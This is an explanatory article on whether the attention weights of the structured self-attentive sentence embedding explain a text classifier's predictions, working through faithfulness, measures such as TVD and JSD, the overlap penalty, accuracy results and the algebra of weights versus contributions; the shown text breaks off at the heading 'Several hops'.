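# Do attention weights in self-attentive sentence embeddings explain a text model's predictions?

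## What attention weights are and what it would mean for them to explain a prediction

An attention weight is a number that a neural network gives to one position in a text before it adds the positions up into a summary. The weights for a text are never negative and sum to 1. A program can shade each word by its weight to produce an attention map. *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) summarised sentences with such weights and offered the maps as a way to see what the summary encodes. Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether the most heavily shaded words are the ones that a model's output depends on. They disagree partly about what "explain" means and partly about which piece of the model the weights describe.

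### From words to a single vector

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Many earlier systems stored a word only as its index in a vocabulary. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that these indices don't capture similarity between words. For example, entry 4,012 is no more like entry 4,013 than like any other. Training adjusts word vectors until words with similar meaning and use, such as "film" and "movie", have similar numbers.

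A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs. "Good" has the same numbers in "a good film" and in "not a good film". A recurrent network brings in the context. It goes through the text one word at a time, and at position $t$ it computes a hidden state, a vector that depends on the current word vector $x_t$ and on the hidden state just before it:

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

$U$ and $W$ are matrices learned in training, and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function. In the textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the previous hidden state as a form of memory that can reach back to the first word. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a more elaborate recurrent network that better retains information from distant words. A BiLSTM runs two LSTMs, one left to right and one right to left, and joins their hidden states at each position.

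In "not a good film", the joined hidden state at "good" draws on "not" from one side and "film" from the other. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used a similar two-way encoder in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They expected each hidden state to centre on the words around its position, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs best. This is a tendency that the architecture does not enforce.

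The model produces one hidden state per word, but the readout, the layers that make the prediction, takes a single vector of fixed size. The hidden states therefore have to be combined into one vector, called a sentence embedding. For example, a three-word text might have the hidden states (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4).

- Keeping only the last state gives (2, 4). In a two-way encoder this means the final state of each direction, joined.
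- Max pooling takes the largest value in each column and gives (3, 4).
- Averaging gives (2, 2).
- Attention with weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 gives the weighted sum (2.6, 2.2).

Averaging is attention with equal weights. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, compared these ways of pooling on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a BiLSTM underneath, max pooling got 84.5% of the test pairs right, attention 82.5% and averaging 78.2%. Attention differs from the other two in that it produces a single learned weight for each position, and it is very tempting to read those weights as an explanation of the prediction.

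### How additive attention sets the weights

The usual mechanism in this literature is additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced. It scores each hidden state with a small neural network and then turns the scores into weights. In the notation of Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*:

$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

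Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and $q$ is the query, a vector that represents the information currently needed. The matrices $W_h$ and $W_q$ map both to the same size so that the network can add them (hence "additive"). The tanh function squeezes every entry of the sum to between −1 and 1, and multiplying by the vector $v$ gives a single score $e_i$. The exponentials make all scores positive, and dividing by their total makes them sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One weight can rise only if others fall, and every position gets some weight because an exponential is never zero.

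In translation, the query has an obvious source, the half of the network that produces the translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, which Bahdanau and colleagues suspected was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their system instead computes a new weighted sum for each word it produces, using the current state of the translating half as the query. When it produces the French "zone", most of the weight falls on the English "Area".

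A classifier that receives a single text has no second input to supply the query. Bastings and Filippova describe two options, either dropping the query term from the formula or making $q$ a trained parameter that is the same for every text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, trained a vector of this kind, which they likened to the fixed question "what is the informative word". They applied attention twice, first over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences of the document. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Natural Language Inference using Bidirectional LSTM model and Inner-Attention*, computed the query from the text itself by averaging its hidden states, then used that average to weight the same hidden states.

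In all these models, training adjusts the attention parameters together with the rest of the network to improve prediction or translation. This objective does not reward weights that a person could read as an explanation. If the weights do explain predictions, that is a by-product of training, so the claim needs testing.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The explanations considered here are local, meaning that each concerns a model's decision on one text rather than its general behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out two standards for judging them. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

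Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give an example of an explanation that could be faithful without being convincing. A system predicts rain and gives the reason that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this as convincing as an account of air pressure and clouds. But if the system did base its forecast on that premise, the explanation is faithful, and the designer badly needs to know what the forecast was based on.

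An explanation can also look convincing without reflecting how the model made its prediction, and this failure is harder to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have no connection to the computation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness. Similarly, an attention map that shades "delicious" in a restaurant review looks right because a human reader would have picked the same word, but this agreement doesn't show that the model relied on that word.

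Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any summary of a complicated computation loses something, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which an explanation fails. They therefore suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They also note that treating a shaded map as a faithful explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. This assumption fails for phrases such as "not good", in which one word changes the effect of the other.

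### Three claims behind one attention map

Suppose that the map for "not a good film" shades "good" the darkest, and that the classifier labels the text negative. Someone who points to the map might be answering any of these questions:

1. Which hidden states enter the embedding, and in what proportion?
2. Which hidden states drive the prediction?
3. Which input words drive the prediction?

The weights show how the embedding is composed, because they are the coefficients of the sum that produces it. A weight of 0.6 means that the model multiplied the corresponding hidden state by 0.6 and added the result to the sum.

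Whether a hidden state drives the prediction depends on the readout as well as the attention weight. The readout may respond strongly to a direction in which a lightly weighted state is large, or use little of what a heavily weighted state contains. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only this link between a state's weight and its effect on the prediction. They called it the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might have to meet, since it sets aside everything before the attention layer.

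A claim about words also has to account for the encoder. Bastings and Filippova observe that attention acts at one point in the computation, on representations that may already include information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that is only 80% from "movie", with the rest from "the" and "good". A large weight there would not show that "movie" mattered. In "not a good film", the hidden state at "good" may well produce the negative label because it has absorbed the "not". An attention map would then mislead readers about the word even though it correctly identified the hidden state. This mistake is easy to make because attention maps print the weights of hidden states on top of words. Most people care about which words mattered, and Jain and Wallace (2019) also asked about words in *Attention is not Explanation*.

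### The measuring tools

Most of the experiments rely on the same few measures, illustrated here with a made-up classifier. It gives "not a good film" a probability of 0.80 for negative and 0.20 for positive, and the table shows what happens when each word is removed in turn.

| Word | Attention weight | Probability of "negative" without the word | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
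| a | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| good | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

**Total variation distance (TVD)** measures how far apart two output distributions are by adding up the absolute differences over all classes and halving the sum. Without "not", the output moves from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.10, 0.90), so the TVD is (0.70 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.70. TVD ranges from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with no overlap.

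The **leave-one-out score** of a word is the change in output when the word is removed and the whole model runs again. Jain and Wallace measure that change by TVD, as in the table. If a review contains two words that are each enough to determine the prediction, removing either one changes the output little, so both look unimportant. Bastings and Filippova add that a text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the word.

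A **gradient score** measures how fast the output changes as a word's input changes slightly. If the output were $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the scores would be 3 and 0.5. These scores measure sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. With $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 4$, the first term adds only 0.3 to the output and the second adds 2. Some researchers therefore multiply the gradient by the input. Jain and Wallace use the plain gradient and hold the attention weights fixed while they compute it, so their score counts a word's effect through the hidden states but not its effect through the weights. They grant that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are enough to interpret a model, but they argue that each has a known meaning, so disagreement with attention weights is at least informative.

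**Kendall rank correlation** measures how well two orderings agree. It is the number of word pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. In the table, the attention weights rank "good" above "not" and the leave-one-out scores rank "not" above "good". The other five pairs agree, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, 0 means they have no correspondence, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. All pairs count equally, so a disagreement about two words with negligible weight lowers the correlation as much as a disagreement about the top two.

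**Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD)** also compares two distributions, and researchers often use it on the attention weights themselves. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}$$

For a text of two words, weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.02, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a JSD of 0.37. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) note in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the maximum is about 0.69, which occurs when no position has weight in both distributions. Serrano and Smith also use JSD to compare output distributions, so interpreting a JSD value requires knowing whether it compares attention weights or outputs.

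A **decision flip** is a change in the class that the model predicts. It is a cruder measure than TVD, and the two can rank changes differently. A move from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) is a flip with a TVD of only 0.10, while a move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40) has a TVD of 0.39 but is not a flip. In the table, only removing "not" flips the decision.

Serrano and Smith count decision flips after **erasure at the attention layer**. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and run the readout again. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way unlike anything in the readout's training. In the example, erasing the weight on "not" leaves weights of about 0.07, 0.80 and 0.13 on "a", "good" and "film". Erasure differs from deleting the word, which would mean running the encoder again and would remove the trace of "not" from the hidden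 state at "good". Because erasure leaves that trace in place, it measures what the hidden state at "not" contributed, which may be very little even when the word itself decided the outcome.

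## The structured self-attentive sentence embedding

Before 2017, most single-text classifiers summarised the text by max pooling, averaging or keeping the last hidden state. Lin and colleagues replaced that step with learned attention weights and computed several weighted sums of the hidden states per sentence. They suspected that carrying the meaning of a whole sentence through to a recurrent network's final state is difficult and unnecessary. If the embedding can draw on every hidden state directly, each state only has to represent the words near it.

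### From hidden states to a matrix

The model first turns a text of $n$ words into $n$ word vectors. A BiLSTM with $u$ numbers in each direction then produces $n$ hidden states of length $2u$, which form the rows of a matrix $H$. Two more steps give the embedding $M$:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_{s2}\tanh\left(W_{s1}H^\top\right)\right), \qquad M = AH$$

The table's last column gives the sizes for a 100-word review, with the settings Lin and colleagues used for reviews and tweets ($u = 300$, $d_a = 350$ and $r = 30$).

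| Matrix | Shape | Size for 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| $H$, the hidden states | $n \times 2u$ | 100 × 600 |
| $W_{s1}$, learned | $d_a \times 2u$ | 350 × 600 |
| $\tanh(W_{s1}H^\top)$ | $d_a \times n$ | 350 × 100 |
| $W_{s2}$, learned | $r \times d_a$ | 30 × 350 |
| $A$, the attention weights | $r \times n$ | 30 × 100 |
| $M$, the embedding | $r \times 2u$ | 30 × 600 |

This is additive attention without the query. $W_{s1}$ corresponds to the matrix $W_h$ in the earlier formula, and each row of $W_{s2}$ to a scoring vector $v$. This model has $r$ scoring vectors instead of the usual one, and each produces separate scores for the same hidden states. The softmax is applied along the rows, so each row of $A$, called a hop, is a complete set of attention weights that sums to 1. $M$ has $r$ rows regardless of the text's length, so the readout's input has a fixed size.

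For the three hidden states used earlier, (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), a hop with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives the row (1.3, 0.6), which is close to the first hidden state. A second hop with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives (2.0, 3.4), which is close to the third. A single hop that split its weight between the first and third words would have blended their hidden states into one vector.

Lin and colleagues use several hops because they observed that one weighted sum usually concentrates on one component of a sentence, such as a group of related words, while a long sentence may have several components that matter. Their example is a sentence made of two clauses joined by "and".

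Using $M$ requires a much larger readout. With 30 hops, $M$ contains 18,000 numbers, whereas max pooling over the same BiLSTM gives 600. The readout for reviews connects all 18,000 to a layer of 3,000 units, which takes 54 million of the model's 55.3 million parameters. Each connection has its own learned strength, so one hop can affect the readout's output strongly and another hardly at all.

### The penalty on overlapping hops

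Nothing in the two formulas prevents all 30 hops from learning the same weights, in which case 29 rows of $M$ would be redundant. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

$$P = \left\lVert AA^\top - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

The entry of $AA^\top$ for hops $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all words, of the product of their weights. For two different hops, this sum measures overlap and is near 0 when they weight different words. For a hop paired with itself, it is the sum of the hop's squared weights, which reaches 1 only if a single word gets all the weight. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ gives each entry's difference from its target, which is 0 for two different hops and 1 for a hop paired with itself. The squared Frobenius norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$, is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so $P$ is the sum of these squared differences.

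For the two hops in the example, each row paired with itself gives 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and the two rows paired with each other give 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.17:

$$AA^\top - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0.66 & 0.17 \\ 0.17 & 0.66 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.34 & 0.17 \\ 0.17 & -0.34 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$P = 2(0.34)^2 + 2(0.17)^2 = 0.289$$

If both hops had the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the overlap would rise to 0.66 and the penalty to $2(0.34)^2 + 2(0.66)^2 = 1.102$. The penalty is about the same, 1.111, if both hops spread their weight evenly over the three words. It is 2 if both hops put all their weight on the same word, and 0 if each puts all its weight on a different word.

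A more obvious way to keep hops apart would be to maximise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, $\sum_k a_k \ln(a_k/b_k)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Lin and colleagues considered it the best measure of diversity in principle but found training with it unstable. They conjectured that maximising many divergences at once drives large numbers of weights to nearly zero. This is plausible because KL divergence has no upper limit. Sharpening the two example hops to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) raises it from 1.46 to 4.45, and still smaller weights would raise it further. The same change reduces $P$ from 0.289 to 0.004, and still smaller weights could barely lower it further.

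Each hop was also meant to concentrate on few words, which KL divergence does not encourage. On a text of four words, hops close to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) are very far apart by KL divergence, although neither concentrates on one word. The penalty $P$ is still about 0.5 for this pair. The third advantage of $P$ was that it needed a third as much computation as KL divergence.

Training minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus the penalty $P$ times a coefficient, which was 1 for the reviews and tweets. The penalty depends only on the attention weights, not on the label or how the readout uses each hop. A map with a few dark words and little overlap between hops is therefore partly a result of the penalty, though which words are dark still depends on the prediction loss.

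### More hops than words

The penalty can reach 0 only if every hop has a word to itself, and a short sentence may have fewer words than the model has hops. $A$ has $n$ columns, so its rows span at most $n$ independent directions. When $r$ is larger than $n$, the $r \times r$ matrix $AA^\top$ must have at least $r - n$ eigenvalues equal to 0 (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of the directions that it leaves unturned). Subtracting $I$ lowers each eigenvalue by 1, which turns those zeros into −1. For a symmetric matrix, the squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. These eigenvalues alone therefore contribute $r - n$, and so

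$$P \ge r - n$$

This situation was routine in one of the three experiments. Lin and colleagues used 30 hops on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of pairs of short sentences introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The first sentence of a pair averages 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the second 8.3. With 30 hops, the penalty is at least 16 for a sentence of 14 tokens and at least 22 for a sentence of 8.

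A constant floor on the penalty would do no harm by itself, since training responds only to what it can change. But having fewer words than hops also changes which arrangements have a low penalty. Suppose that 14 of the 30 hops each take a different word and the other 16 spread evenly over the sentence. The penalty is then 17.3, close to the floor. If every hop instead settles on a single word, with two or three hops on each word, the penalty is 36, which is worse than the 30.3 for spreading all 30 hops evenly. On short sentences, then, the penalty no longer pushes every hop towards a single word, which was half of its purpose.

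### Accuracy on three tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the model on three classification tasks. The first was to predict a Yelp review's star rating, from one to five, with 500,000 reviews for training and 2,000 for testing. The second was to predict which of five age bands a tweet's writer belonged to, using the Age dataset, with 68,485 tweets for training and 4,000 for testing. The third was SNLI, the sentence-pair task on which Conneau and colleagues compared ways of pooling.

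"A Structured Self-Attentive SentenceEmbedding" trained two baselines of its own on Yelp and Age, a BiLSTM with max pooling and a convolutional network (CNN), which reads short overlapping windows of words. The table gives test accuracies, including those of two variants of the attention model.

| Model | Yelp | Age |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with max pooling | 61.99% | 77.40% |
| CNN with max pooling | 62.05% | 78.15% |
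| Structured attention | 64.21% | 80.45% |
| Structured attention, no penalty | 61.74% | 79.27% |
| Structured attention, reduced readout | 63.86% | 77.32% |

The full model beats the better baseline by 2.2 percentage points on Yelp and 2.3 on Age. The Yelp lead amounts to about 43 of 2,000 reviews, and each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the Yelp result is less certain than reporting it to two decimals implies.

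The attention model also has a much larger readout, with 54 million connections against about 1.8 million in the max-pooling baseline, which feeds 600 numbers into a layer of 3,000 units. Lin and colleagues built the reduced version to save parameters, by connecting each group of readout units to only one row or one column of $M$, but it also serves as a control for size. On Yelp, the reduction shrinks the whole model from 55.3 to 4.1 million parameters and lowers accuracy by only a third of a point, so the large readout explains little of the lead there. On Age, it shrinks the model from 73.2 to 2.1 million parameters, and accuracy drops just below that of the BiLSTM baseline, so the Age result may come largely from the size of the readout.

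For SNLI, the attention network had 150 units instead of 350, and the penalty coefficient was 0.3. The model encoded the two sentences separately with the same parameters, then multiplied transformed versions of their embeddings and classified the result. It reached 84.4% accuracy, against 84.6% for NSE, a memory-augmented network that was the best competing model that also encoded the sentences separately. Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, which catalogues published results, lists later models that encode the sentences separately at up to 87.4% and models of any type at up to 93.1%.

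A BiLSTM with plain pooling soon scored higher than the attention model on both Yelp and Age. Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, used splits of the same sizes and reached 65.00% on Yelp and 82.30% on Age with max pooling. Averaging the hidden states gave 65.30% and 81.78%. Their system also had better word vectors, including features computed from each word's spelling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. But it shows that a model can do these two tasks at least as well without learned attention weights. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that learned weights identify words that other models miss.

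### What the penalty and the extra hops contributed

Removing the penalty lowered the score by 2.5 points on Yelp and 1.2 on Age. On Yelp, the model without the penalty scored slightly below both baselines, so thirty hops that could duplicate one another did no better than max pooling. On Age, it still scored above both baselines.

On SNLI, Lin and colleagues observed that the penalty still made the hops more diverse and more focused, but accuracy was similar with and without it. The shortage of words may be part of the reason, although they did not investigate this. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to read the weights as an explanation, since the attention changed visibly while the predictions stayed about as good. It leaves open whether the two models relied on different words or on the same words but distributed their weights differently.

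Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different penalty. Their attention gives each position a separate weight for every number in its hidden state. Their penalty pushes two hops apart only until the distance between them reaches a threshold, and it doesn't push either hop to concentrate its weight on a few positions. The penalty raised accuracy from 65.25% to 66.15% on Yelp and from 82.18% to 82.63% on Age, but lowered it from 86.4% to 86.2% on SNLI. A variant that pushed apart the hops' parameters instead of their attention weights reached 66.55% on Yelp. So some of the benefit of diverse hops doesn't depend on constraining the attention weights directly.

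To measure the effect of the number of hops, Lin and colleagues trained separate models with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 hops on Age and on SNLI. The models with one hop performed about as well as other single-vector embeddings. Models with several hops did clearly better, but results were comparable between 10 and 30 hops. A model with 30 hops may therefore contain many it doesn't need, and their weights look no different on a map from those of hops that the readout depends on.

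### Two kinds of attention map

Each row of $A$ can be drawn as a separate map, which gives 30 maps for one text. Lin and colleagues used these maps to see what each row of the embedding encodes. Because 30 maps are a lot to study for a text as short as a tweet, they also added up the weights each word receives over all hops and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. In the example with two hops, the totals are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, which become 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. They described this summed map as a general view of what the embedding mostly focuses on. The sum can mislead, however, because the readout need not use the hops equally.

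The main display in "A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding" shows summed attention maps for ten Yelp reviews, five with one star and five with five stars. The reviews are a random sample of test cases in which the model gave its prediction a probability above 0.8. According to the paper, the maps of most short reviews shade all the key factors behind the extreme score. In longer reviews, the maps miss some. One five-star review has much of its weight on "so much fun" and little on "highly recommend" and "amazing food".

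They counted this as a failure of the model to capture everything relevant. But the model was confident about that review, and the attention map fits several explanations for its confidence. "So much fun" may have been enough on its own, the lightly weighted praise may have mattered more than its shading suggests, or the hidden states at "so much fun" may have carried information from other parts of the review. Deleting "highly recommend" and rerunning the model would have been a first step toward distinguishing these explanations.

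The choice of examples also limits what we can conclude from the attention maps. One-star and five-star reviews tend to be full of strong words, so almost any method that favours strong words would produce sensible maps for them. A harder test would have included three-star reviews, or reviews the model got wrong, where a person cannot guess in advance which words should be dark.

The second display uses one randomly chosen tweet to compare two models trained separately on Age, one with the penalty and one without. It shows six of the 30 hops for each model, along with the summed map. Without the penalty, the hops largely repeat one another and much of the summed weight falls on "it", which Lin and colleagues considered not very relevant to the writer's age. With the penalty, the hops differ and the summed map concentrates on "mail-replies spam". The summed maps of three Yelp reviews also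 shifted towards the parts the researchers judged important.

The second map for the tweet is easier to accept, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because each map belongs to a different model. The unpenalised model was still more accurate than either baseline, and it may have relied on the hidden state at "it", which can carry information from neighbouring words. The display contains no measurement of whether either map shows what its model relied on.

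### What Lin and colleagues claimed about interpretation

Lin and colleagues presented the model as a way to extract "an interpretable sentence embedding". They described the visualisation as a side effect of the design that offered an easy way to see "what specific parts of the sentence are encoded into the embedding". They also wrote that interpreting the embedding becomes "very easy and explicit" and, more cautiously, that a map for one hop "gives hints" about what the corresponding row encodes.

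These are mostly claims about the embedding, the first of the three questions that an attention map might answer. They are true by construction for hidden states, but the phrase "parts of the sentence" extends them to words. The discussion of the Yelp maps goes further, referring to factors that "contribute to an extreme score", which is most naturally read as a claim about what drives the prediction.

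They did not test that claim. They did not remove the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changed, alter the attention weights of a trained model, or compare the weights with another measure of importance. Their ablations measured accuracy, which a penalty can improve whether or not the resulting maps identify the words that matter. Their evidence for the maps was that the highlighted words looked right to the people who had built the model, which is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

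This was normal at the time. *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems* (2018) listed such maps as the most widely used way to evaluate attention, and judged them better for visualisation than for analysis. Jain and Wallace cited several papers that had treated attention weights as a source of insight into models, and added that one of them had done so himself. As far as they knew in 2019, nobody had formally tested the assumption that the weights provide such insight.

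### Later uses

The pooling step has outlasted the recurrent classifiers Lin and colleagues designed it for. In speaker recognition, *SoCov* (2025) describes the multi-hop version, applied to short frames of audio. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention* (2026) uses a single hop to summarise proteins and drug molecules, and describes it as concentrating the summary on "pharmacologically relevant positions".

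Du, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Level Structured Self-Attentions for Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction*, adopted the whole design, including the penalty. Relation extraction means working out from text how two named things are related, for example that Maryland contains Baltimore. Their training labels came from a database. If the database lists a relation between two names, every sentence that mentions both is labeled with that relation, even if the sentence expresses something else. Du and colleagues used nine hops over the words of each sentence and another attention layer over the sentences that mention the same pair.

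On news text from the *New York Times*, each system's score was the average percentage of correct predictions among its top 100, 200 and 300. A system with several hops over words scored 81.5%, against 76.6% for an earlier system with one set of weights over words and one over sentences. Using several hops over sentences as well raised the score to 82.8%. The earlier system also had a different recurrent encoder, so the hops may not account for the whole difference.

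Du and colleagues showed the attention maps of all nine hops for a sentence about someone born in Baltimore, Maryland. The older system had put most of its weight on "baltimore" and little on "maryland". The new hops mostly concentrated on one position each, with weights of around 0.98, and Du and colleagues credited the penalty for the variety among them. But four of the nine concentrated on blank tokens, which the system adds to bring every sentence up to 70 positions. The penalty probably encouraged this, since a hop can satisfy it as well by attending to a blank that no other hop attends to as by attending to a word. A blank can't be a reason for linking Baltimore to Maryland. Either the encoder had carried information from the sentence into the blank positions, or the readout had learned to make little use of those four hops' rows in the embedding. The attention weights would be around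 0.98 in both cases, so they can't show which happened.

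## What the mathematics shows about weights and contributions

Lin and colleagues wrote that each attention weight corresponds to "how much contribution" the hidden state at that position makes. Similar statements are still common. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026), for example, describes its weighted sum as a vector that "emphasizes the most informative tokens in the review". A few lines of algebra are enough to check such claims for a classifier with a simple readout.

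### Weight times readout score

Take a classifier with two classes, one set of attention weights and a linear readout. The readout multiplies the embedding by a learned vector $w$ to get a logit $y$, a number whose sign decides the class. With $a_t$ for the attention weight at position $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state there,

$$y = w \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t = \sum_t a_t\,(w \cdot h_t) = \sum_t a_t z_t, \qquad z_t = w \cdot h_t$$

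The readout score $z_t$ is the logit the classifier would produce if position $t$ had all the weight. Position $t$ therefore contributes $a_t z_t$ to the logit, not $a_t$. Sun and Lu (2020) published the formula in this form in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* and called $z_t$ the token's polarity score.

The table gives an example with three positions and a logit of 0.5. The last column shows the logit after erasure at the attention layer.

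| Position | Attention weight | Readout score | Contribution | Logit after erasing the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.67 |

The position with the largest attention weight contributes nothing to the prediction. Position 2 has half as much weight but supplies all the positive evidence. Position 3 counts against the prediction, which an attention map can't show because attention weights are never negative.

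A contribution of zero is not the same as having no effect, however. Erasing position 1 raises the logit from 0.5 to 1.25, because the other two positions take over its weight. In general, erasing position $t$ changes the logit by

$$\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\,(y - z_t)$$

Erasing a position therefore changes the logit when the position's readout score differs from the logit. Position 1 was diluting the evidence from position 2. Erasing position 1 causes the largest change, but only erasing position 2 flips the decision.

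The contributions also depend on where the zero point of the readout scores is set. Because the weights sum to 1, we can add 1 to every readout score and subtract 1 from the total without changing the logit, whatever the weights are. The three contributions would then be 0.6, 0.9 and 0, with a constant of −1, but the erasure results would stay the same. There is more than one reasonable way to measure a position's effect, but all of them require the readout scores as well as the weights.

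Contributions are exactly proportional to the weights only if every position has the same readout score. The attention map then correctly shows each position's share of the logit, but the logit equals that score whatever the weights are. A recurrent encoder can come close to this case by making the hidden states of a text similar.

### Many weightings, one prediction

In the example, the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) also give a logit of 0.5, although they remove all weight from the most attended position. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but the weights (0.03, 0.49, 0.48) give the same logit.

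Such alternatives usually exist. A text of $T$ words has $T$ weights, and an alternative weighting must sum to 1 and give the same logit. Each of these two equations removes one degree of freedom, so the weightings with equal output generally form a set of dimension $T - 2$. With three words, this set is a line segment from (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). For a film review of 179 words, it has 177 dimensions. The count assumes that the readout scores are not all equal and that every weight is above zero, which leaves room for a small change in any direction. The softmax guarantees the second condition.

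Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general version for transformer attention heads. If the weighted sum is a vector of $d_v$ numbers, the set of attention weights that leave it unchanged has dimension at least $T - d_v - 1$. A single logit is the case $d_v = 1$.

An attention map might answer how the structured embedding was formed or why the model made its prediction, and the same count separates these two questions. Each row of $M$ has 600 numbers, so the count guarantees alternative weights with the same row only for texts of more than 601 words. For shorter texts, the row generally determines the weights. The prediction constrains them far less. A five-star classifier's output depends only on the four independent differences between its five logits, while 30 hops over 179 words have 30 × 178 = 5,340 weights that can vary freely. This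 leaves 5,336 dimensions in which changing the weights changes the embedding but not the prediction.

The dimension does not measure how far apart the weightings are. If the readout scores are still 0, 2 and −1 but the logit is 1.9, every weighting that produces this logit gives position 2 a weight of at least 0.95, so the possible attention maps are nearly alike. A logit close to the highest readout score in the text requires most of the weight to be on positions with high scores. The weights are almost fixed if only one position has such a score, but if a long review has twenty, the weight can be divided among them in many ways.

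Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, suggest that this freedom may be harmless in text classification, because a film review can contain several passages that would each be enough for a favourable label. Many different attention maps would then each point to a sufficient reason. But none would be the only correct map, and a reader who sees just one cannot tell that the others exist.

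Another objection is that the model has to be able to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative only if the attention computation could generate it. In Lin and colleagues' model, the scoring vector of a hop has 350 entries, so for a single text of up to 350 words, some choice of vector would generally produce any given set of weights. But the same vector also sets the weights for every other text, so the requirement is much harder to meet for many texts at once. The counting argument therefore shows only what is possible for one text with its hidden states held fixed. Whether alternatives exist beyond that case has to be tested by searching for them in trained models.

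Naim and Asher propose replacing the weights with a unique representative of the equal-output set. They project the weights so that only the output and the sum of 1 are preserved. In the three-position example, every weighting with a logit of 0.5 projects to (0.32, 0.39, 0.29). Projected weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher claim that they never are and can therefore be read as ordinary attention. With the same readout scores, the weights (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) project to (0.43, −0.13, 0.70). The projection also raises position 1 from 0.01 to 0.43, although its readout score is zero. For a single logit, the projected weights are unique because they depend only on the readout scores and the logit, so they don't show which of the equal-output weightings the model used.

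### Several hops

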